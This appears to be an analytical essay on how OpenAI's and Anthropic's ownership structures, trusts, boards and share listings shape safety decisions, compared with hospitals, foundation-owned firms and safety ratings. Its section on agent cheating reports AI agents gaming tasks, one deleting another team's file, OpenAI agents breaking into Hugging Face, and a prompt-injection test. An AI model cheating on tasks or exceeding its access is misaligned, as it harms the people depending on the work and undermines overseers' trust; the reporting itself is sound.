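Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote. The OpenAI Foundation says he takes the possibility of a catastrophe seriously and has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He also advises the US government body that tests AI models. He will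 stay out of all its model evaluations to avoid a conflict of interest, so the government loses some of his expertise.

Christiano's appointment met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board. California's agreement instead says that "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. That could mean that someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a new member did. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though "just barely".

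### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for breach of charitable trust, alleging that they had used assets for something other than the charitable purpose they were given for, and for unjust enrichment, alleging that they had kept gains that were not fairly theirs. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the for-profit structure, and make the defendants give the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

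In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, Tabios reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Its role was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's. The time limit for suing usually starts when someone knows, or should know, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk sued in 2024.

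OpenAI won, but the court did not approve its conduct. The verdict did not settle whether the founders' promises to donors created a charitable trust, or how far a nonprofit may move its main work into a company that investors partly own. Musk would have to overturn the ruling on timing before he could get an answer to either question on appeal.

The attorneys general have not settled these questions either. Their decision not to object is not a court ruling, and California's agreement by its terms does not determine anyone's rights in other cases. A donor who waits too long can lose the right to sue. But Bonta and Jennings can still sue the Foundation's directors over later breaches of duty, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

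### The stock market listing

On the day of the recapitalisation, Altman said a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI because of how much capital it would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). It expected the news to leak and had not decided when to list (Telecompaper, *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*).

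Within days of OpenAI's IPO filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company, which investors then valued at $852 billion. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that New York demanded records on advertising, health data and the treatment of minors. States can ask any company about these subjects, regardless of who owns it.

In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Weak investor demand may have been another reason. By December 1 OpenAI had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of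 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion toward its fundraising target, and its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

People who buy listed shares will not be able to elect OpenAI's directors. They will also have trouble predicting when the board may ignore their financial interests, because the company's certificate does not define "safety and security decisions". Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses such risks. Clearer disclosure would also help the public, because a narrow definition of those decisions would leave the safety committee with less power than the agreements suggest.

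### Capital and the mission

OpenAI's main defence is that it could not have pursued its mission without a for-profit business. Altman testified that having one was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Microsoft alone invested about 100 times what donors had given, which supports his point about the need for money. Taylor adds that the value of the Foundation's stake grows with the company, and that the Foundation can spend the money on its charitable work.

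But OpenAI needed that much money only because it chose to build the most capable models itself. A smaller nonprofit could have studied safety or tested other companies' models. The founders wanted a leading institution, however, and an organisation without leading models would probably have had less influence over the technology. This is a reasonable argument for building them, but it weakens the more OpenAI behaves like its competitors.

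OpenAI's need for capital explains its for-profit arm much better than it explains the 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. Investors kept funding OpenAI after it dropped that plan, and its valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion in under eight months. They had won uncapped returns, which seem to have mattered more to them than choosing the board.

*OpenAI Report Card* argues that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has shown it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit. Some of the evidence is serious, including the critics' count of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. One was its Preparedness team, dissolved shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can reorganise its safety work without doing less of it, but California's attorney general began investigating the incident and sued OpenAI in November 2026.

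The critics also list business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such contracts can be fair if directors with no stake in them approve the terms. But OpenAI's board decides which of its directors count as independent.

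Two of the report card's charges are weaker than they look. It says that California's agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the signed text contains no such requirement. The closest term lets the Foundation use the company's staff and resources without paying for them. The report card also says that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI did remove "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, but the agreement left the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate unchanged.

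### Who held power in practice

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit has had the legal power to choose who runs the business. When the board used that power in 2023, staff were able to overturn its decision because they could leave for Microsoft. In 2024 investors had no right to change the company's structure, but they could make their funding conditional on a new one. The board agreed to a plan that would have given up its control, and two elected attorneys general did more than the directors to preserve that control.

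But staff and investors did not get everything they wanted. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors because outside officials could go to court to defend OpenAI's charitable purpose. Legal control seems to have been strongest when someone independent of OpenAI's staff and investors could enforce it.

The safety committee's power may be easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss Altman. Employees who would not accept losing their chief executive might accept a delay of a few months, which would not force them to choose between him and the board. But their shares are worth much more now than in 2023. If Altman opposed a long delay and senior researchers threatened to leave, the committee would face much the same pressure as the directors who dismissed him.

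## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a stock market listing

Anthropic began in 2021 as a for-profit company, so it never had a nonprofit to convert or a charity for attorneys general to defend. It relies instead on its duties as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and on a trust that elects directors. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a single share that carries a majority of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

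### The trust's first three years

In 2023 Anthropic issued the trust's five trustees a special class of stock that let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the last step to November 2024.

A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust on their own, and the required majority rose as the company's technology became more powerful. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and think it protected investors from trustees who answer to nobody and might harm their own mission. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained instead that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Both concerns are reasonable, but no threshold could fully satisfy both, because raising it to make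 trustees less dependent on investors also makes bad trustees harder to remove.

The trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. By April 2026 it had put four people on a board that had grown to seven seats: Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

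The trust's appointees therefore made up a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks that spring. For months afterwards, while Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing, they had three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's main power is to fill board seats, so the long vacancy is hard to explain.

### Five classes of stock

For the trust's first three years, outsiders could not read its terms. Days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque. Anthropic then published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

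Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but 49.9% in total on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
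| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust's share carries votes only on the trust's own directors. A partner cannot vote with its Class N shares, but it can sell them at full value because they generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a fund for public benefit.

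The seven founders who control the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). A majority of the group decides how to cast the share's votes. If no majority agrees, the votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the group, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

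The founders need very little equity to keep this control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven own about a tenth of the company. Each could give away 98% of those shares and keep a say over the Class F vote, so the seven could own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still win every general vote. Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, by contrast, come from shares with economic value, and he would lose control if he gave away enough of them.

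Separating votes from wealth in this way could make it easier for the founders to be cautious. A delay that cost Anthropic $5 billion would cost each founder about $70 million today, and about $14 million once they had given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to do. But they would also lose less if they managed the company badly, and other shareholders could not replace them.

### If shareholders want a faster release

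Suppose Anthropic's board chooses the $5 billion delay from the earlier example, and investors propose a resolution asking for the model's immediate release. If the founders cast the Class F votes against it, the resolution would fail by 49.9% to 50.1% even if every Class A vote supported it. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

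If the founders deadlocked, the resolution would pass, because the Class F votes would then also split 90 to 10. While all seven founders are in the group, they can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if at least one abstains. If one left, the remaining six could deadlock by splitting three against three. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke. Those votes would have more influence in a deadlock, when Class A decides the result.

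Even if the investors won the vote, the company might not release the model, since American boards can usually treat such resolutions as advice. The investors also couldn't elect a more impatient board, because the trust and the founders together choose all the directors. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes, which removes the takeover threat that drives Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift", at least while the Class F share exists.

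Investors could also sue. Now that Anthropic is listed, they would need to hold $2 million of its stock, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price. But the *Drakes Landing* decision suggests they would probably lose.

Some investors have more influence through money than through votes. Shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise capital and pay staff in stock. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts as well as shares, and a supplier with no votes may have more say over a release date than all the public shareholders. Broadcom agreed to accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of chip rent, at 9% interest, and Google can tie some of its promised funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much funding a delayed release would put at risk. Sharma's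 test, whether the authority to pause still holds after a missed revenue target, also applies to these contracts.

### If the trust wants to remove directors

Now suppose the founders want to release the model at once, the directors agree, and the trustees think that would be reckless. The trust can remove the directors it elects without a vote by any other shareholder. But it cannot remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board, because the founders' votes decide those seats.

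The trust needs four of the seven seats for a majority, but it can fill the fourth only with the consent of the committee that the founders are expected to control. If the trustees replaced all four directors and the committee rejected their fourth candidate, the board would split three to three, with one seat empty, and a motion to delay the release would fail. The motion can pass only if the fourth director already agrees with the trust, or if the committee accepts a candidate who does.

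With four votes, the trust's directors could delay the release or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, though he would remain a director. They might then face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but those shares have no monetary value, so the rule would do little to keep staff from leaving.

The trustees would also have to find out about the danger in time. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz states, but mainly through the directors it chooses.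 Choosing new directors and calling a board meeting could take longer than the few days before a release.

### If the founders and employees want to overrule the trust

Under Anthropic's certificate as of September 2026, other shareholders could not cancel the trust's share without the trust's consent. The trust agreement was still secret, and loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the power to end the trust, which once reassured investors, now belongs largely to the founders and employees.

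To use it, the founders would first have to agree among themselves, then win the support of employees, whose Class E shares let them vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". The more employees who must agree, the stronger this check on the founders. Some employees presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission and might side with the trustees, but most of them probably also own shares that would lose value in a long delay.

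Nobody outside the company would be well placed to object. Attorneys general were able to defend OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity, but Anthropic's trust is not one. Stockholders who can sue to enforce the trust's terms would have no breach to sue over if the founders and employees had followed them.

Defenders can say that somebody has to be able to correct bad trustees, and that employees understand the technology better than investors do. This is a fair reply to critics who ask who watches the trustees, but the founders are among the people the trust was meant to restrain. If the founders and staff agree on a dangerous release, the trust offers little protection. It is more useful when they disagree, or when the pressure for a release comes from investors.

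The trust becomes stronger as founders leave. If at least five of the seven left and the Class F share lapsed, public shareholders would elect the minority of directors and the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but the founders can delay this as long as at least three of them stay.

### The listing

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. In November, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale held at the same time. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, 7% above the offering price.

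The offering price valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion, well above the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May, but below the more than $2 trillion that some reports had suggested (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The offering shows that investors will put very large sums into a company even when they cannot elect a majority of its board. This weakens the argument that OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to raise money.

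The listing is less informative about the trust itself, because ordinary companies with multi-class stock raise similar sums and investors had already accepted founder control at Meta and SpaceX. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

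Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not explain the difference. Investors are so eager to buy shares in the most promising companies that the founders can demand more votes, and those companies might have done just as well without the extra votes.

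Some of the buyers also had other reasons to invest. Google and Broadcom, for example, earn money when Anthropic grows. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, but this halved the $20 billion of further funding that Anthropic could request from it. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and helps it pay the rent, bought about $1 billion.

Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the trust. Investors may value the trust because it makes Anthropic's products more credible to customers, or they may expect it never to interfere with profit. The share price is consistent with both explanations. A decision by the trust's directors that cost shareholders several billion dollars would provide more evidence.

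### Who the trustees are

The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat at the time of the October filing. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving.

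The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise that the trustees are meant to have, but none of these four became known for work in that field. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety specialist who is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, used to be a trustee. He left in April 2024 for a government job, according to the post that called the trust powerless. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that at least one of the board members the trust chose has shown no visible focus on existential risk.

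The trustees' defenders can argue that trustees need to choose directors, not evaluate models, and that people who have led independent institutions may be good at resisting pressure. Bernanke ran a central bank whose independence lets it make unpopular decisions. In Anthropic (2026), he said that what comes of AI's potential will depend partly "on the institutions we build around it". This defence would be more convincing if the trust had chosen at least one AI safety specialist as a director. Narasimhan has some relevant experience, since drugmakers must test their products and win official approval before selling them.

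In one respect, Anthropic's trustees are more independent than most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, because they do not sit on the board whose members they choose. But existing trustees consult Anthropic when they choose new ones. And in August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, trustees who might later want to work for Anthropic have an incentive to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period before they could take a job there would weaken that incentive.

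So far, the trust is known to have elected directors, chosen new trustees, advised the company and commented on its work. It is not known to have removed a director or stopped a release. It may also have influenced decisions in private, since managers might drop a plan if they expect the trustees to object. The public cannot tell whether the trust, or OpenAI's safety committee, has had this kind of influence.

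The trust's commentary appears at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish a public benefit report every year, more often and more openly than Delaware law requires. The 2026 report measures progress towards five goals: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety practices universal and backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

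Anthropic chose these goals and assesses its own progress towards them. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take that progress "on faith", and gives examples that outsiders could check, such as the time Claude saves health officials writing reports on an Ebola outbreak. Such examples are good evidence that Claude is useful, but little evidence of whether Anthropic accepts lower profits to reduce risk. The goals can also conflict, so directors could defend either a release or a delay as serving the public benefit.

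## Whether the form of ownership changes what companies do

Anthropic's trust is three years old and OpenAI's present structure is one year old, so there has been little time to see whether either changes how a company behaves. Hospitals, nursing homes and foundation-owned manufacturers have much longer records, and there are enough of them to compare.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled 15 studies of American hospitals, covering about 38 million patients. They found that the risk of death was 2% higher in private for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died in a nonprofit hospital, about 51 would die in a for-profit one. The difference looks larger in nursing homes. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing home quality. In 40 of them, every statistically significant comparison favoured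 nonprofit homes; the same was true of for-profit homes in only three. But different kinds of home may attract different patients, and most such studies can only partly correct for that.

Researchers can better judge the effect of ownership when the same institution changes its form of ownership. Karen Joynt and colleagues followed 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010. Their profit margins rose more than those of similar hospitals, but their death rates did not get worse. Mark Duggan studied hospitals after California began paying them extra for treating many poor patients. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals competed equally hard for the most profitable of these patients, and the nonprofits mostly saved the extra money instead of spending it on better care. So nonprofit status alone did not make these hospitals less interested in revenue.

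Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used records of 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays in American nursing homes. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data between 2000 and 2017.

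Comparing the same homes before and after a purchase shows deaths rising by only about 2%. But the homes also began to take healthier patients, which hides part of any harm. The researchers therefore compared patients by how far they lived from a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and living near a private equity home has little to do with how ill someone is, so this works somewhat like assigning patients to homes at random. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the risk of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%, or about 16 more deaths per 1,000 patients if 150 would have died anyway. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% rise and 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

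Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. But the homes hired more registered nurses, and the sickest patients seem to have fared no worse. Gupta and colleagues also cite research finding that private equity improved staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not.

This study shows that a stronger push for profit can kill people when customers are frail, find quality hard to judge and pay mostly with public money. It does not show that nonprofits are safer, because all the homes were for-profit before and after the sale. Gupta and colleagues think that private equity homes would probably behave better if government payments rewarded better patient outcomes. That supports changing the rules as much as changing the owners. The parallel with AI is also incomplete, because these patients were customers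 rather than bystanders.

### Bosch and other companies owned by foundations

Foundations own many large companies in northern Europe, including the brewer Carlsberg. In a 2018 paper, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Advocates often cite this research for the figure that such companies are about six times as likely as others to last 40 years. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well financially as the rest.

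These results weaken the claim that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be well run. The survival figure probably overstates the effect of ownership, because founders usually leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and successful companies tend to last anyway.

Patience is also different from concern for outsiders. The Augustinus Foundation in Denmark, for example, is a large owner of Scandinavian Tobacco Group, which makes cigars. In the earlier AI example, a patient owner who cared only about the company would still face a delay that costs $5 billion and saves the company $1 billion.

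Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, is the industrial company most similar to the AI designs. After Robert Bosch's death, the executors of his will arranged for different bodies to hold most of the shares and most of the votes. A charitable foundation now owns about 94% of the capital but has no vote, while a separate body, the Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. If Bosch paid out €100 million, about €94 million would go to the foundation's work in areas such as health and education, and the people who control the company would receive almost nothing from their votes.

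| | Who has control | Who has the main claim on profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bosch | Industrietreuhand, with almost no capital | A charitable foundation, with about 94% |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation with about 77% of the votes | Other shareholders, with about 72% |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the board, and the founders choose the rest | Shareholders |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Other shareholders, with about 74% at the 2025 restructuring |

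Anthropic's trust resembles the Industrietreuhand, since both have power without a share of the profit. But the Industrietreuhand includes current and former Bosch managers, whereas Anthropic's trustees must have no financial stake in the company. Bosch also grew mostly on its own earnings. It has kept its arrangement since 1964 without having to satisfy outside investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars.

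Bosch's record on harm to outsiders is mixed. It made engine software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision. In September 2025 Bosch announced another 13,000 job cuts. An ordinary carmaker under the same pressure might have cut more, but nothing suggests that separating votes from profit made Bosch unusually careful.

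The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has used its power to change who runs the company. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which wanted to replace more of the board, and sooner, than they did. But the foundation wanted the company to respond faster to competition, so it was not giving up profit for the public's benefit.

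### What research shows about PBCs

Researchers have learned much less about whether public benefit corporations (PBCs) behave differently, partly because the form is new. Most early studies look at paperwork and fundraising. J. Haskell Murray checked 100 benefit corporations and found in 2015 that only 8% had published the yearly public benefit report their states required. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in PBCs. That is encouraging for founders raising money, but it may mean that investors do not expect the form to cost them much.

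xAI gave up the form altogether. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Nevada records show that it had dropped this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. In the spring of that year, Fan and Nguyen were still studying xAI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company with a novel structure inspired by worries about safety. If outsiders can take more than a year to notice that a company has dropped a legal commitment, the commitment was probably not putting much pressure on it.

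xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. In between, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised to share such results. It also removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its safety policy. This would fit a story in which losing PBC status made xAI less careful. But xAI was only about a year old when it dropped the status and had published little about safety, so there is no careful earlier period to compare.

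### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Its founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to a 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. But they had already sold DeepMind and could no longer insist on such a structure. Google had paid for the research and did not want to give up control of it, and it ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

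Google DeepMind is a useful comparison, since some of its founders shared the worries of OpenAI's founders but it became part of an ordinary company. It has still done some things that earn no obvious profit. In 2022, for example, it published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which anyone may use for free.

### Ratings of safety policies

Two groups have graded AI companies in ways that allow a rough comparison. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

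Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at what companies promise. They scored the published safety policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. The last column below leaves out governance.

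| Company | Form | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 | 20% | 23% |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | Ordinary company | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |

The two mission-driven companies take the top two places in both ratings. If form had nothing to do with the scores, two particular companies out of nine would do this in a given rating only one time in 36. The pattern is probably not luck, but something other than ownership could produce it.

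Ordinary companies also differ widely from one another. In the index, Google DeepMind is much closer to OpenAI than to Mistral, a French company that came last with 0.33. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in about half a year without changing its ownership. xAI was in fourth place more than a year after it gave up its benefit status, and only later fell to seventh.

The ratings also partly reward companies for having special structures, since "Company Structure & Mandate" is one of the index's 37 headings. Removing it would change little for Anthropic, which led five of the six areas. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is less secure, since outside the governance area it had a better letter grade in only two of the other five. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, removing governance shrinks Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind and Meta from about 13 points to 6, and OpenAI overtakes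 Anthropic. Their governance criteria include a senior risk officer and internal audits, which any ordinary company could have. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is neither a nonprofit nor a PBC, had the second-highest governance score, although the raters' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write its policy.

Companies may also be more or less careful than their written policies suggest, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their score for Anthropic covers a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse that revision because it weakened the company's commitment to pause.

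That change is more informative than any of the scores. A mission-driven structure should protect costly commitments such as a promise to stop development when a danger appears, whatever competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned such promises, according to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it. The same four companies once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed that position. On both questions, competition and government demand seem to have mattered more than the form of ownership.

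### How often AI agents cheat

Tests of AI models at least measure behaviour instead of promises. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each variant five times.

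OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated the most, in 62.8%.

Differences between models from the same company weaken this apparently strong evidence for mission-driven companies, because ownership cannot explain them. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of its successor, Opus 5.5. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute think the causes lie in how developers train and align their models, CyberScoop reports.

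The ranking also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the same institute tested five older models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. OpenAI's three cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. Google's newest models are among the best on another Gray Swan test, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

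Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs OpenAI's safety committee and sits on its Foundation's board. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI. But it keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the result.

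Even a perfect test of cheating would be weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because customers dislike agents that cheat, which gives an ordinary company a good commercial reason to fix the problem. OpenAI had an especially strong one after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Mission-driven ownership is supposed to make a difference when safety costs a company more money than it brings in.

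### Founders choose both the form and the policy

Founders who worry about catastrophe are more likely both to choose a special ownership structure and to spend money on safety, so companies with such structures may spend more on safety even if the structure has no effect. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, wanted to work on safety, and would probably have done so in an ordinary company too. When Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, its trust could elect only one of five directors, so the trust can hardly have forced the company to adopt the policy.

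Statisticians could separate the two explanations if there were hundreds of AI companies and some had acquired their structures by chance. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and they also differ in age, wealth, customers and nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI are so different that treating them as two examples of one form of ownership is questionable.

Their structures may still have effects that these comparisons cannot detect. A charter can, for instance, attract cautious staff or remind directors of a purpose they might otherwise forget. It could also protect a safety policy after the founders leave, but this is untested at both companies because Altman still runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic.

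### What would count as better evidence

A more convincing case would be one in which someone used their power under the special structure to force a decision on managers who opposed it, and the decision cost the company a lot of money. The evidence would be stronger if a competitor with ordinary owners had faced the same choice and made the opposite one. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee blocked a model that Altman wanted to release, the company lost $5 billion, and Google released a similar model that month. Even if the committee was wrong about the danger, the structure would clearly have changed what the company did.

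No known decision meets all of these conditions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to take him back, and the dismissal was not a choice between a specific profit and a specific danger. Anthropic's founders voluntarily held back their most capable model, and no public evidence shows that the trust has ever stopped a release.

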